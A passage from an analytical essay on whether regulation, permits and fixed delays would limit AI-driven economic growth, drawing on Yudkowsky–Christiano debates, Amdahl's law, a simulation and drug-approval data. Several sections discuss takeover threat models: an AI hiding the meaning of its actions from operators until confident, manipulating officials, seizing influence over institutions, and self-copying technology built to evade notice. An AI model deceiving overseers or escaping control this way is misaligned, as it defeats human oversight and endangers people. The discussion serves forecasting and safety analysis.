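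Proponents of this view cite England, which tried to keep its Industrial Revolution technology at home by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export machines. From the 1780s to the 1840s people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and the government eventually repealed the bans as futile. This is good evidence that a country can't easily keep a valuable technology from foreigners who want it, but weaker evidence that it can't stop its own residents from building something, because a factory is much harder to hide than a blueprint.

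Much of their argument has the same gap. They mostly discuss rules about AI, such as limits on training or on the use of copyrighted data, but much of the friction that Cowen and Clancy describe comes from other rules. If anyone could train a powerful AI at home, a ban on AI would be nearly impossible to enforce, but the factory would still need a building permit.

They do consider laws that would keep people involved in certain work, for example in courtrooms and hospitals, and another part of their paper helps to show how much such laws might matter. Let f be the share of tasks that AI doesn't do, and suppose that AI does the rest in unlimited quantity. Output then rises by a factor of

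f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

where ρ, as before, describes how well one kind of work can stand in for another. If f is a tenth and ρ is −1, output rises a hundredfold. The formula in the discussion of Baumol gives only tenfold for the same case, because it leaves everyone in their old jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu move the freed workers and equipment to the tasks that remain. If the law reserved permit decisions for people, ten times as many people might be making them. That would do a great deal for queues, once the agencies had hired and trained the new staff. It would do nothing for a thirty-day notice period.

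Regulation could also prevent explosive growth by slowing automation without stopping it. If output rises a hundredfold at a steady rate over seventeen years, it grows by about 31% a year. If the same rise takes forty years, annual growth is about 12%, which is below the 30% threshold but still nearly five times the rate that Cowen expects. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation may cause delay, but they see no compelling reason to be confident that it would hold growth near historical rates for several decades.

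Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a few places could become havens for robot factories and grow enormously rich, so his version of the argument doesn't require most governments to change their minds. He cites the United Arab Emirates, which built up Dubai and Abu Dhabi partly by offering businesses a favourable environment. He thinks the Emirates would let the factories in if American rules kept them out and hosting them could multiply Emirati income a hundredfold, and that this success would push stricter countries to follow. Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses the related possibility that authoritarian states would have an advantage.

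One of Shulman's own examples shows that a rule can survive even when lifting it would bring large gains. Legal limits on building have pushed the price of housing in New York and San Francisco to several times the cost of construction, and the limits remain. Much of the gain from lifting them would go to builders and to people who don't live there yet, while current residents elect the councils. The people who control a rule will change it only if they receive enough of the gain or fear what will happen otherwise. Shulman thinks AI would offer governments far more than housing does. But a haven would also need advanced chips, and the United States already restricts their export to a number of countries.

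The capabilities that make reform so profitable might also make it unpopular and lead governments to add rules. In the second part of the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman says that clear evidence of spectacular capabilities would create much more political momentum for measures such as a pause in AI development. Erdil and Besiroglu also acknowledge that large, visible failures of AI systems could frighten people into restricting them.

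### The 2023 exchange between Besiroglu and Clancy

Besiroglu and Clancy held their debate in the spring of 2023, when GPT-4 was new. Besiroglu gave a 65% chance that growth would become explosive once AI had automated the vast majority of tasks. He defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's average rate, lasting at least a decade. Clancy put the chance at 10% to 20%. He noted that ten years of growth at 20% would bring about as much progress as ninety years at the ordinary rate.

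Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks", with regulation prominent among them. He listed planning permission, environmental assessments, drug trials and clearance for autonomous aircraft, and said that future rules on AI itself would add to these. He thought governments would eventually update the old rules, but only through slow and messy democratic policymaking. In his view, no single bottleneck had to stop explosive growth, because different ones would slow different sectors and Baumol's effect would shrink the share of the economy held by any sector that escaped.

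Besiroglu agreed that regulation had arguably slowed nuclear energy, human genetic modification and gene drives, which spread engineered genes through wild populations, but he doubted that it would hold back AI in the same way. The cost of training a given AI system was falling by roughly 60% a year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $10,000 ten years later. The incentives to get round the rules would also have little precedent. He raised the possibility, which he called very unfortunate, that AI would make human labour nearly worthless and help to suppress protest, so that those who profited from growth could shape the regulations. Overall, he found it hard to be confident either way about the effect of regulation.

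Clancy replied that these arguments assumed a very powerful AI and then added theories about how politics would respond to it. If the bottlenecks kept AI from becoming that powerful, the enormous gains that were supposed to get the rules removed would never appear. This objection is serious where reform has to come before the gains, but it is weaker if even one country allows the factories, because others could then see the gains before changing their own rules.

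By the end of the debate, Besiroglu recommended a probability between 25% and 75%. His review with Erdil, later that year, put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. That fits his earlier numbers, since 65% of the 80% chance he gave that sufficiently capable AI would arrive this century is 52%. These estimates are more than three years old, and both men may have changed their minds. Clancy proposed meeting again to compare notes once GDP per person had tripled, which would take about 55 years at 2% growth and six years at 20%.

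## The view that friction holds only until AI passes a threshold

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned for about two decades that AI might kill everyone. He agrees with Cowen that institutions will keep useful AI out of much of the economy. But he thinks this will last only until some system becomes capable enough to act without anyone's permission, and that the world would then change or end very quickly.

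He made this case in September 2021, while responding to a 2018 essay in which Paul Christiano had argued that AI would transform the economy gradually. The two then debated it in an online chat. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about cases such as vaccines. Yudkowsky wrote that people could already design a vaccine in a day, and that "the rest of the time is bureaucratic time rather than technology time". An AI that did the design in an hour would therefore get almost nobody vaccinated sooner. (His "bureaucratic time" includes trials, which are partly physical time.)

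He says much the same about other industries. In his view, regulation accounts for most of the cost of aeroplanes and medical technology, and flawless machine translation would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place because few of them are about language. He also thinks governments could double world output by opening their borders and letting people build houses, yet they don't. Since the prospect of gains that large hasn't changed the rules, he sees little reason to expect that the prospect of gains from AI will.

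Christiano listed things AI could help make, including solar panels, robots, semiconductors and power lines. Some jurisdictions might refuse to build them, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. Yudkowsky replied that the whole developed world rejects open borders without anyone coordinating this. Immigration shows that rules can persist even when lifting them could bring huge gains, but it is weaker evidence about factories, because countries often compete to attract factories but seldom migrants.

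Yudkowsky concluded that the economy rewards only inventions clever enough to get around the rules altogether. E-gold, an early digital currency, ran into trouble with the US authorities, and a version that worked 10% better would have had the same trouble. Bitcoin had no company behind it that the authorities could close, and it grew enormously. Likewise, he expects AI to have little effect on output while it needs permission and an overwhelming effect once it doesn't.

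Yudkowsky therefore expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. Christiano pointed out that the recent rate was nearer 3% or 4%, though this doesn't affect the argument. If Yudkowsky is right, Cowen could forecast growth correctly for years without that being evidence that AI was safe.

### Where the threshold lies

The threshold depends on what an AI can do before people stop it, rather than on a particular level of intelligence. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. This AI would not act, because it would expect them to catch it. A slightly better AI, confident of hiding everything, would act, so a small gain in skill would change behaviour completely. According to Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), growth would look disappointing while an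 AI held back.

This argument holds only if the AI has something to hide and judges its own chances accurately. An AI that overestimated them would act too early, and its failure would warn people.

Yudkowsky also thinks that getting self-driving cars approved quickly would require an AI that could manipulate officials. He advises against building one because he considers manipulation the most dangerous skill to give a system that its developers want to be able to correct. A careful developer's cars would therefore have to wait for ordinary approval. He adds that any AI able to transform the world quickly against bureaucratic resistance, even on its owner's orders, would be powerful enough to escape control if its developers had made a mistake. This doesn't apply where offices choose to use AI, as Shulman expects them to, because the AI then has no resistance to overcome.

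Yudkowsky's model for sudden change is a nuclear chain reaction. If each fission causes an average of 0.999 more, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size over 10,000 generations, but if each causes 1.001 more, it grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves itself could cross a similar threshold. Alexander doubted the comparison because nothing in AI research corresponds to the neutrons that a reactor loses, so any AI that can reliably improve itself is already past the threshold in some sense. The remaining question is how long each improvement takes.

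### Christiano's case for gradual change

Christiano thinks the most dangerous AI system would be only slightly better than earlier systems at anything it could do. If one AI could improve itself explosively in a day, another could have done so in a month several years earlier. Companies would also have strong reasons to sell the earlier systems. He therefore expects AI to be in wide use, probably with revenues in the trillions of dollars, before any system could take over.

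Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, which means it grows by nearly 3% a year. Doubling in eight years would require growth of about 9% a year, and doubling in four years about 19%. If Christiano is right that takeoff will be slow, people would see growth at those higher rates, and have time to react to it, before it reached 100%.

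History mostly supports him. The research project AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled over some period without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another in the six thousand years before that. Output estimates for those periods are very rough, but it doesn't seem to have happened since, even in the Industrial Revolution. But no earlier technology could act on its own or improve its own design.

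Yudkowsky's main counterexample comes from evolution. Chimpanzees have most of what makes a human brain work, he argues, but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies are trying to make useful systems and would quickly adopt any simple change that made those systems much more useful. Yudkowsky answered that breakthroughs often come from places where few people are investing, as when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane. He thought most of the money could go into one kind of AI while a small group built a more dangerous kind.

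Gradual change in Christiano's sense could still be very fast. He described AI doubling the speed of AI research, doubling it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. If each interval were half the one before, the intervals would add up to

6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months

In practice some physical limit would end the series, but much of it could be over within a year. A factory that applied for a grid connection at the start might still be waiting a year later. Permit delays could therefore keep even Christiano's kind of takeoff out of the growth figures, at least for a while.

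Christiano also conceded that friction might make the eventual change more sudden. He thought a fast takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. In that case, institutional delay would make the later jump larger. There is little sign of such reluctance in software, where, according to Narayanan, AI already writes nearly all the code at many companies.

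Neither man was certain about the speed of takeoff. Alexander reports that Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a slow takeoff, as Christiano defined it, at 69%, down about four points after the debate.

### Growth and revenue as warning signs

Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a bet that would settle their disagreement, because both expected steady progress for years, and events would clearly favor Yudkowsky's view only when the world ended. They eventually bet on when an AI would win a mathematics competition. This bet can't test the claim about bureaucracy, because an AI doesn't need a regulator's approval to win. Yudkowsky did say that world economic growth of 10%, clearly caused by AI, would look like the beginning of what Christiano had predicted.

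Growth is nowhere near that. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025, and the US economy by 2.3% (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). AI is already affecting those figures, because spending on it is offsetting the energy shock from the war in the Middle East (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). But building data centres adds to output whether or not the AI inside them later gets past regulators. Cowen and Yudkowsky would both expect figures like these, and so would Christiano at an early stage.

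AI companies' revenue is a more sensitive test, since it can rise long before total output does. You and Bye (2026) calculate in *An update on AI’s most important number* that the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. They put the whole market for generative AI at around a thousandth of the world economy. In October, Mills (2026) put OpenAI's rate at $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. That correction doesn't undermine the combined figure, because You and Bye had counted only a little over $40 billion for OpenAI.

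If the two companies' revenue tripled every year, it would pass $1 trillion in just over two years. Christiano said in 2021 that AI could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year merely by drawing on existing spending on technology research, so the figures don't yet favour his view. Revenue in the trillions without a catastrophe would favour it. You and Bye suggest that the acceleration in 2026 may have come from coding agents reaching a critical level of ability. That fits Yudkowsky's view too, because he had said that if he were to bet on a sudden jump in income, it would be in a lightly regulated field such as coding assistants.

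Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, objects to using GDP to measure takeoff at all. He thinks people should care about the "point of no return", when humanity loses most of its ability to reduce the risk from AI. AI would cause both this loss and faster growth, but the two might require different AI abilities and take different amounts of time to follow once AI has them. Anyone who expects them to arrive together therefore has to explain why.

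Cost is one reason they might not. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction might pay that much for a brilliant strategist. Speeding up the world economy also means designing products, testing them and building factories, whereas a hostile AI might only need to persuade the people in charge that its safeguards worked. Kokotajlo accepts that growth could speed up first, but he argues that the order is uncertain enough to make GDP a poor warning sign. He would rather track smaller failures that people could learn from, how worried people are about AI, and whether many groups or only a few have the most advanced systems.

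He compares this with European colonial expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth didn't pick up much until the nineteenth century. The comparison is weaker for the conquering countries. Estimates from the Maddison Project imply that Britain's population grew about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, so someone watching Britain closely might have noticed a change before 1700.

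Other economic statistics have problems too. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* considers the ratio of capital, such as machines and buildings, to output. This ratio might rise at first, as companies installed machines before automation was extensive enough to raise output much, and fall later as each machine produced more. The standard accounts also leave out some productivity gains.

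### Sites, suppliers and permits

All this assumes that an AI could have enormous effects without first going through the economy. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018), one of five linked essays about Nick Bostrom's arguments, disputes that. It accepts that superintelligent AI will probably arrive one day, but denies that the AI could gain decisive power within days. The AI would need computers, electricity, raw materials, factories and people to maintain them. It might also have to train workers and hire lawyers to obtain permits, write contracts and lobby governments. The essay argues that this would take years or even decades.

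The essay's best point is that the AI couldn't take these steps in a more convenient order. It couldn't ignore the law until it was strong enough to defy governments, and it couldn't become that strong without building things the law controls. Better machines would speed up construction, but somebody would first have to build the factories that make them. New technology also needs experiments on real materials, because most simulations that might replace those experiments require far more computing power than anyone has.

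An AI that followed the rules would therefore be slow, and one that broke them would have to hide a great deal of building.

In a comment on *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, Denkenberger replied that an AI could start with a tiny amount of technology that copied itself, with "no lawyers required". A gram of something that doubled every day would weigh only about a tonne after twenty days but about a thousand tonnes after thirty, so people might not notice until very late.

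Other commenters doubted that this would stay hidden or work at all. Unusual orders might attract attention, large-scale extraction of scarce materials would be visible, and anything released into the environment would have to compete with existing organisms. Each doubling also needs as much new material as all the previous ones combined, so growth would slow once local supplies ran short. Denkenberger answered that the details were only examples, and that a superintelligent system might think of something better. It might, but the same reply could be made to almost any practical objection, so it adds little evidence that such a technology is possible. The AI would still need to run experiments before it had the first gram.

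A better reply is that the AI might not have to build much. Governments, armies and companies already have sites, suppliers and permits, and an AI that gained influence over the people who run them could use these resources. Kokotajlo points out that Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years. He started with a small force and relied heavily on local allies, so he didn't have to build a huge fleet and arsenal first. Two years is much longer than the days Bostrom's critics have in mind, but shorter than many waits for a grid connection.

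### A route through few institutions

Yudkowsky's claim could hold even if AI couldn't overcome bureaucracy in general. A system that couldn't get a factory approved could still be very dangerous if it had one route to large effects that passed through few institutions.

Work done entirely on computers comes closest to avoiding friction, because an AI could improve software on machines that already have power and permits. It would still have to act through people or equipment to affect anything else. Influencing people in authority also requires no construction, but those people have to trust the AI, and rivals, courts or subordinates may resist their orders. Self-copying technology could in principle bypass nearly everyone, but it has the least evidence behind it.

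Causing harm generally takes fewer permissions than building something useful, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on slow adoption to prevent misuse. But institutions can make harm harder to cause. A company that rents out computers can check who is using them and for what, an AI developer can monitor its own systems, and a government can require several people to confirm an important order. If these checks work, an AI needs more ability to get past them, which raises the threshold, but slower building permits would not strengthen the checks.

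## How much a fixed delay limits a faster agent

The O-ring model deals only with mistakes. To work out how much a two-year wait matters to an AI that does everything else in an afternoon, we can use a calculation from computer engineering. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against machines that split a task among many processors. About 40% of the instructions that computers carried out were for managing data, which he called housekeeping, and these seemed to have to run in sequence. He thought a specialised machine might halve this share but almost certainly couldn't cut it to a third. He concluded that housekeeping alone would limit many processors to five to seven times the speed of one.

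His paper had no equations, but Amdahl's law, the rule that engineers drew from it, takes only a few lines. Suppose a project takes time T, nobody can shorten a share f of that time, and everything else becomes s times faster. The project then takes

f·T + (1 − f)·T/s

and dividing the old time by the new one gives the total speed-up:

S = 1 / [f + (1 − f)/s]

As s grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and S approaches its upper limit of 1/f. If a fifth of the time is fixed, the whole project can't become more than five times faster. Most of that gain comes from making the rest of the work ten times faster, which gives a total speed-up of 3.6. Making it a hundred times faster gives 4.8, and a thousand times gives 4.98.

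Speeding up only a small part of a project achieves even less. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI agents that design computer hardware, gives an example where writing a candidate design takes 20% of the time. Using AI to write it 20 times faster makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster, and writing it instantly would make the job 1.25 times faster.

### An invented factory

The figures in this example are invented. A factory takes 1,000 days from first sketch to opening, and the stages run one after another. First the owner gets an AI that works 100 times faster than people, then the offices get equally fast AI, and finally the legislature waives the notice periods.

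| Stage | Days without AI | Fast applicant | Fast offices as well | Notice periods waived as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 200 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Form-filling | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Queues | 250 | 250 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Notice periods | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Construction | 360 | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| Total | 1,000 | 703 | 455.5 | 365.5 |
| Speed-up | 1 | 1.42 | 2.20 | 2.74 |

The owner's AI saves 297 days. An infinitely fast AI would save only three more, because the applicant can't shorten the other 700 days. In a project like this, Cowen is right that most of the extra intelligence of later models would be wasted.

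Fast offices save another 247.5 days if the queue shrinks in proportion to their speed. In the simple queueing model, the queue would shrink even more, but that could save at most 2.5 more days.

The notice periods take up 9% of the original project but 20% of the 455.5 days that remain once everyone else is fast. Waiving them saves 90 days in either case, but an owner who has already removed the other delays has more reason to complain about the notice periods. This gives some support to the idea that fast AI would increase the pressure to change rules.

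With the notice periods gone, construction takes all but five and a half of the remaining days, so further reform of the paperwork could save five and a half days at most. But a country that abolished all the paperwork and had no AI would finish this factory in 560 days, well ahead of the fast applicant who still has to wait for everyone else. These figures are invented, and different ones could easily reverse that comparison.

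Steps in real projects also overlap. Suppose the 90 days of notice run while the application waits in the 250-day queue. The factory then takes 910 days without AI, and waiving the notice periods saves nothing. Once AI speeds up the applicant and the offices, the factory takes 453 days, and waiving the notice periods saves 87.5 days. A study of where projects lose time today could therefore miss a delay that would matter a great deal once the other work is faster.

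The fixed share may not be entirely fixed either, because an owner whose AI designs quickly can use extra design work to shorten construction. Twenty days of the AI's time is equivalent to 2,000 days of ordinary design. If spending 20 days on design instead of 2 produced a factory that took 10% less time to build, the owner would add 18 days of design and save 36 days of construction. Amdahl acknowledged that engineers had overcome one bottleneck after another, but he said that bottlenecks persist because they are hard to remove.

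### A three-year research project

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, apply the same arithmetic to a hypothetical 36-month research project, with 24 months of thinking and writing and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are biological processes that cannot be sped up. They estimate that AI systems available in 2025 would double the speed of everything else, shortening the project to 19.5 months. They estimate that a far more advanced AI would speed up the thinking and writing 100 times and the other laboratory work 25 times. The project would then take 3.6 months, and the three fixed months would rise from 8% of the total to 83%.

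They treat only biology as fixed, but they also report that ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average. If that wait stayed the same and no other work could happen during it, the shortest version of the project would take five to eight months instead of 3.6.

Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers whether the large speed-ups were plausible. Most thought the figures for designing and running experiments were too high, but four of the seven who answered about ethics approval found a hundredfold speed-up plausible. The sample is tiny, but these researchers, who have to get such approvals, thought them easier to speed up than the science. All eight also expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit.

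Even if an office could work faster, the time saved would depend on how much of the delay is spent working. In one study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, peer review of a scientific paper took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours on it per round. An AI that read a hundred times faster would save just under six hours per round if the paper still sat unread for weeks. The journal would get the full benefit only if it let the AI start when the paper arrived.

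### Can a capable enough AI have no slowest step?

People have also argued over how Amdahl's law applies to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and greatly speed it up. One critic called the scenario a bet against the law, because some part of the research would probably stay slow. In the discussion *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a participant suggested reading each of the scenario's milestones as a claim about the AI's weakest relevant ability. A "superhuman AI researcher" would then have to beat people at every research task, including any that would otherwise hold it up. In *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the critic admitted misunderstanding the scenario's definition of such a researcher, but still found such large speed-ups hard to accept.

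The suggested reading covers work but not waiting. If an AI beats people at every task, no human task has to slow it down. A fixed delay could still slow it down, because being better at tasks doesn't make the delay any shorter.

Another suggestion in the same discussion was that a capable AI might compensate for slow steps by choosing its experiments very well. Each experiment would still take a fixed time, but the AI would need fewer of them.

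### Luuk's simulation

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated this with agents that look for improvements by testing one hypothesis at a time. There are 100 real hypotheses, and some become testable only after an agent has confirmed others, much as later discoveries build on earlier ones. Most scenarios also include decoys that never help. An agent picks a hypothesis, spends a fixed time testing it, and keeps the change if it raises the agent's overall score. Luuk measured how long each agent took to make its last gain.

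The agents differ only in how well they choose. One with intelligence β picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a share r of the available hypotheses would help, its chance of picking a useful one is

π(β) = β + (1 − β)·r

Luuk gave the "superintelligent" agent a β of 0.9 and the "regular" one a β of 0.1. If one hypothesis in ten is useful, the superintelligent agent picks a useful one 91% of the time and the regular agent 19%, so the superintelligent agent succeeds 4.8 times as often. If only one in a hundred is useful, the rates are 90.1% and 10.9%, and it succeeds 8.3 times as often. As useful hypotheses become rarer, this ratio approaches 9, the ratio of the two β values, but never exceeds it.

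That ceiling follows from the numbers Luuk chose and doesn't measure anything about real AI. If a regular researcher found the best idea one time in a hundred instead of one in ten, the ceiling would be 90. The agents in the model also all think equally fast, because choosing takes no time.

Luuk ran six scenarios 100 times each, and within each run every agent faced the same problem. Luuk modeled the approval steps as ten hypotheses that take much longer to test than the rest, and placed them where the most later discoveries depended on them. The times below are averages in simulation units, which don't convert to calendar time. The random agent almost never picks deliberately (its β is 0.0009).

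| Scenario | Set-up | Random | Regular | Superintelligent | Regular ÷ superintelligent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 70% known at the start, no decoys | 22.8 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% known, three decoys per real hypothesis | 300 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 10% known, nine decoys per real hypothesis | 814 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital with approval steps | Same, but ten tests take 20 times as long | 927 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
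| Physical | 10% known, nine decoys, every test takes 100 units | 80,626 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical with approval steps | Same, but ten tests take five times as long | 79,062 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

(The random agent's slightly shorter time with approvals in the physical setting is probably chance.)

In the digital setting, approval steps cut the superintelligent agent's speed advantage over the regular agent from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, and over the random agent from 77.2 times to 18.0 times. Luuk concludes that such steps slow superintelligent agents disproportionately. This is true in relative terms, because the superintelligent agent took 4.9 times as long as before and the regular agent only 1.6 times. Amdahl's law predicts this, since an agent that wastes little time on anything else spends a larger share of its time on approvals.

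In absolute terms, however, the approval steps delay the superintelligent agent less than the regular one, by 41 units compared with about 56. The superintelligent agent still finishes first, and its lead grows from about 80 units to about 95. In the physical setting, its lead also grows, from about 7,800 units to about 8,200.

These numbers are useful for different purposes. The ratio measures how much of the benefit of intelligence remains after the delays, which is what Cowen cares about, while a rival company would look at the lead. Someone worried about a sudden takeoff might care more about the superintelligent agent's own time, because an increase from 10.5 to 51.5 units would give people about five times as long to notice what was happening.

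### What the simulation assumes

Approvals would probably delay a sensible planner less than they delay the agents in the model. Those agents rank hypotheses by gain per unit of time, so the superintelligent agent leaves the slow approvals until last. It also does one thing at a time, so it sits idle while it waits for an approval. A factory owner would apply for the permit on the first day and keep designing the factory while waiting.

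A more basic limitation is that the delays are fixed. Luuk calls the fixed time per test the model's "strongest structural commitment" and grants that better instruments could make later tests much faster, though somebody would first have to develop and check them. The length of an approval is also fixed, which Shulman disputes when he predicts that the offices will use AI. If an approval took no longer than any other test, the digital scenario with approval steps would be the same as the one without them, and the superintelligent agent would again need 10.5 units. The simulation therefore can't settle the disagreement between Cowen and Shulman, because it only calculates what would follow if Cowen were right that the delays will last.

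*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists ways an AI might get around slow experiments. It might think of a faster test that is just as reliable, or run many quick, unreliable tests at the same time and combine the results. It might test many things in one complicated experiment and do the difficult analysis needed to separate the results, or build equipment that runs experiments faster. These are good reasons to doubt that physical tests have a fixed length, although a trial that looks for effects after five years would be hard to shorten in any of these ways. They help much less with approvals, because an applicant can't replace a thirty-day notice period with several shorter ones that run at the same time.

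The model also leaves out competition. Each agent searches alone, so none competes for a place in the queue, copies another's discoveries or gains anything by finishing first. No agent can skip an approval either. If the superintelligent agent could skip every approval in the digital setting while a regular rival waited, their times would be 10.5 and 146, a ratio of about 14, compared with 8.6 in the scenario with no approvals. Approval rules could therefore increase the advantage of an AI that ignores them over rivals that obey, which is close to what Yudkowsky fears.

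### Many projects at once

Amdahl's law limits how fast one project of a given size can go. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people rarely use a bigger computer to do the same job faster. He and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. In these programs, 0.4% to 0.8% of the work had to run in sequence. By Amdahl's formula, the machine should have been roughly 110 to 200 times faster than a single processor, but they measured speed-ups of more than 1,000.

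They got these results by giving the machine larger problems, such as a simulation with a finer grid, and the time spent on fixed steps like loading the program didn't grow with the problem. If those steps take a share s′ of the time on a machine with N processors, then one processor would need

s′ + N·(1 − s′)

times as long to do the same work. This rises in a straight line as N grows and has no ceiling.

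A company can do the same with factories. If its AI starts one every week and each takes 703 days, nothing opens for nearly two years. After that, a factory opens every week, and about a hundred are under way at any time. Halving the delay would bring the first opening forward and halve the money tied up in unfinished factories, but one factory would still open each week. Growth can therefore be very fast despite long approvals, provided the company has enough money, sites and builders.

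Amodei applied a version of this argument to jobs in May 2026. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will spend all their time on the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. This matches 1/f, which is ten when f is one tenth. But the gain is in how much each person gets done, and it depends on there being ten times as much work to do. It would not shorten the wait for a client whose contract needs two weeks of a regulator's attention.

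Running projects in parallel doesn't help someone who needs one particular result soon. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to work that people share with AI agents, reaches a similar conclusion. More agents can complete more routine tasks in the same time, but a new kind of problem still requires human thinking.

Running projects in parallel also fails when each project depends on the results of the one before. Suppose a test takes 90 days and each design has a 5% chance of working. Testing designs one at a time would take 20 rounds on average to find one that works, or nearly five years. Testing 60 at once would give a 95% chance of finding one within 90 days. But if the final product needed ten improvements, each building on the last, even unlimited parallel testing would take at least ten rounds, or 900 days.

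Amodei relies on this difference when he predicts that AI will speed up biology. He thinks most of the important discoveries are independent of one another, so AI could pursue many of them at once. But researchers have to repeat slow experiments a certain number of times to learn what they can't deduce. He is therefore open to 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. The average pace would be at least as high in the first case, but he finds it more plausible because a delay of about a year per drug matters much less over a decade than over a single year.

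Shared facilities are the other obstacle. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) describes laboratories that run experiments remotely for many users, where experiments often queue for an instrument. A human scientist might propose a handful of follow-up experiments a week, while an AI agent can propose hundreds of variants an hour. If an agent proposed 300 an hour around the clock and the laboratory could run 50 a day, the laboratory could test only one proposal in 144. More proposals would then help only if the agent was good at choosing among them.

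Notice periods can all run at once, but applications to the same permit office share its limited capacity. An office that decides ten applications a year would need ten years to decide a hundred. A company could spread its applications over a hundred offices, but the factories might still need the same few crews of electricians.

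## How much of real-world delay is administrative

The invented factory lost 340 of its 1,000 days to queues and notice periods. Few real projects have such a breakdown. Officials usually record when an application arrived and when they decided it, but not whether anyone was working on it in between. Their records therefore measure how long formal approval takes, but little of the delay in the rest of a project.

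### Medicines

Companies test a new drug on people in three phases. Phase I mostly checks safety in a small group, phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and phase III usually compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a large group. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives average lengths for 2011–2020 of 2.3, 3.6 and 3.3 years, followed by 1.3 years for the regulatory process, for a total of 10.5 years. If the regulator decided on the day the application arrived, the process would still take 9.2 years, which is only 1.14 times as fast. Laboratory and animal work before the trials adds about 31 months, according to ASPE, the planning office of the US health department, and a faster regulator wouldn't shorten most of that either.

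Some estimates are lower. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) found a median of about 8.3 years from the first human study to marketing approval. That figure includes the regulatory review, and more than seven years would remain without it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews drugs much faster than it did before a 1992 law let it charge companies fees to pay for reviewers. *US Food and Drug Administration Approvals, Regulatory Pathways, and Review Time* (2025) reports that the median review fell from 26.6 months before the law to 10.0 months since 2012. For novel drugs approved in 2024, the median was 11.7 months, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*. But Jonathan Darrow of Harvard and his colleagues found that clinical development had not become shorter, according to MDedge's *Expedited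 review programs not shortening drug development*. They couldn't rule out that it would have grown longer without the expedited review programmes.

After a drug is approved, an insurer or health service often still has to agree to pay for it. AJMC's *Drug Development-to-Reimbursement Timelines Show Little Progress Over a Decade* (2026) reports a study of drugs approved between 2014 and 2024. The median time from the first human trial to reimbursement was 9.3 years in the United States, 8.9 in Germany and 11.1 in France. France and Germany share a European regulator, and the study followed 412 drugs in each, so most of the 2.2-year gap between them must arise after approval, while French officials decide whether to pay. This administrative delay is much longer than the FDA's entire review, and AI in the payer's office might shorten it.

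The trials also involve paperwork. Researchers need contracts with hospitals and approval from ethics committees. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite average ethics approval times of 50 to 138 days. No official record separates the time spent on paperwork from the time spent treating and observing patients. If a quarter of trial time were administrative, the administrative total would be 3.6 of the 10.5 years, and 6.9 years would remain even if every administrative step were instant. The quarter is only an assumption, but the true share would have to be much larger for paperwork to take up most of the timeline.

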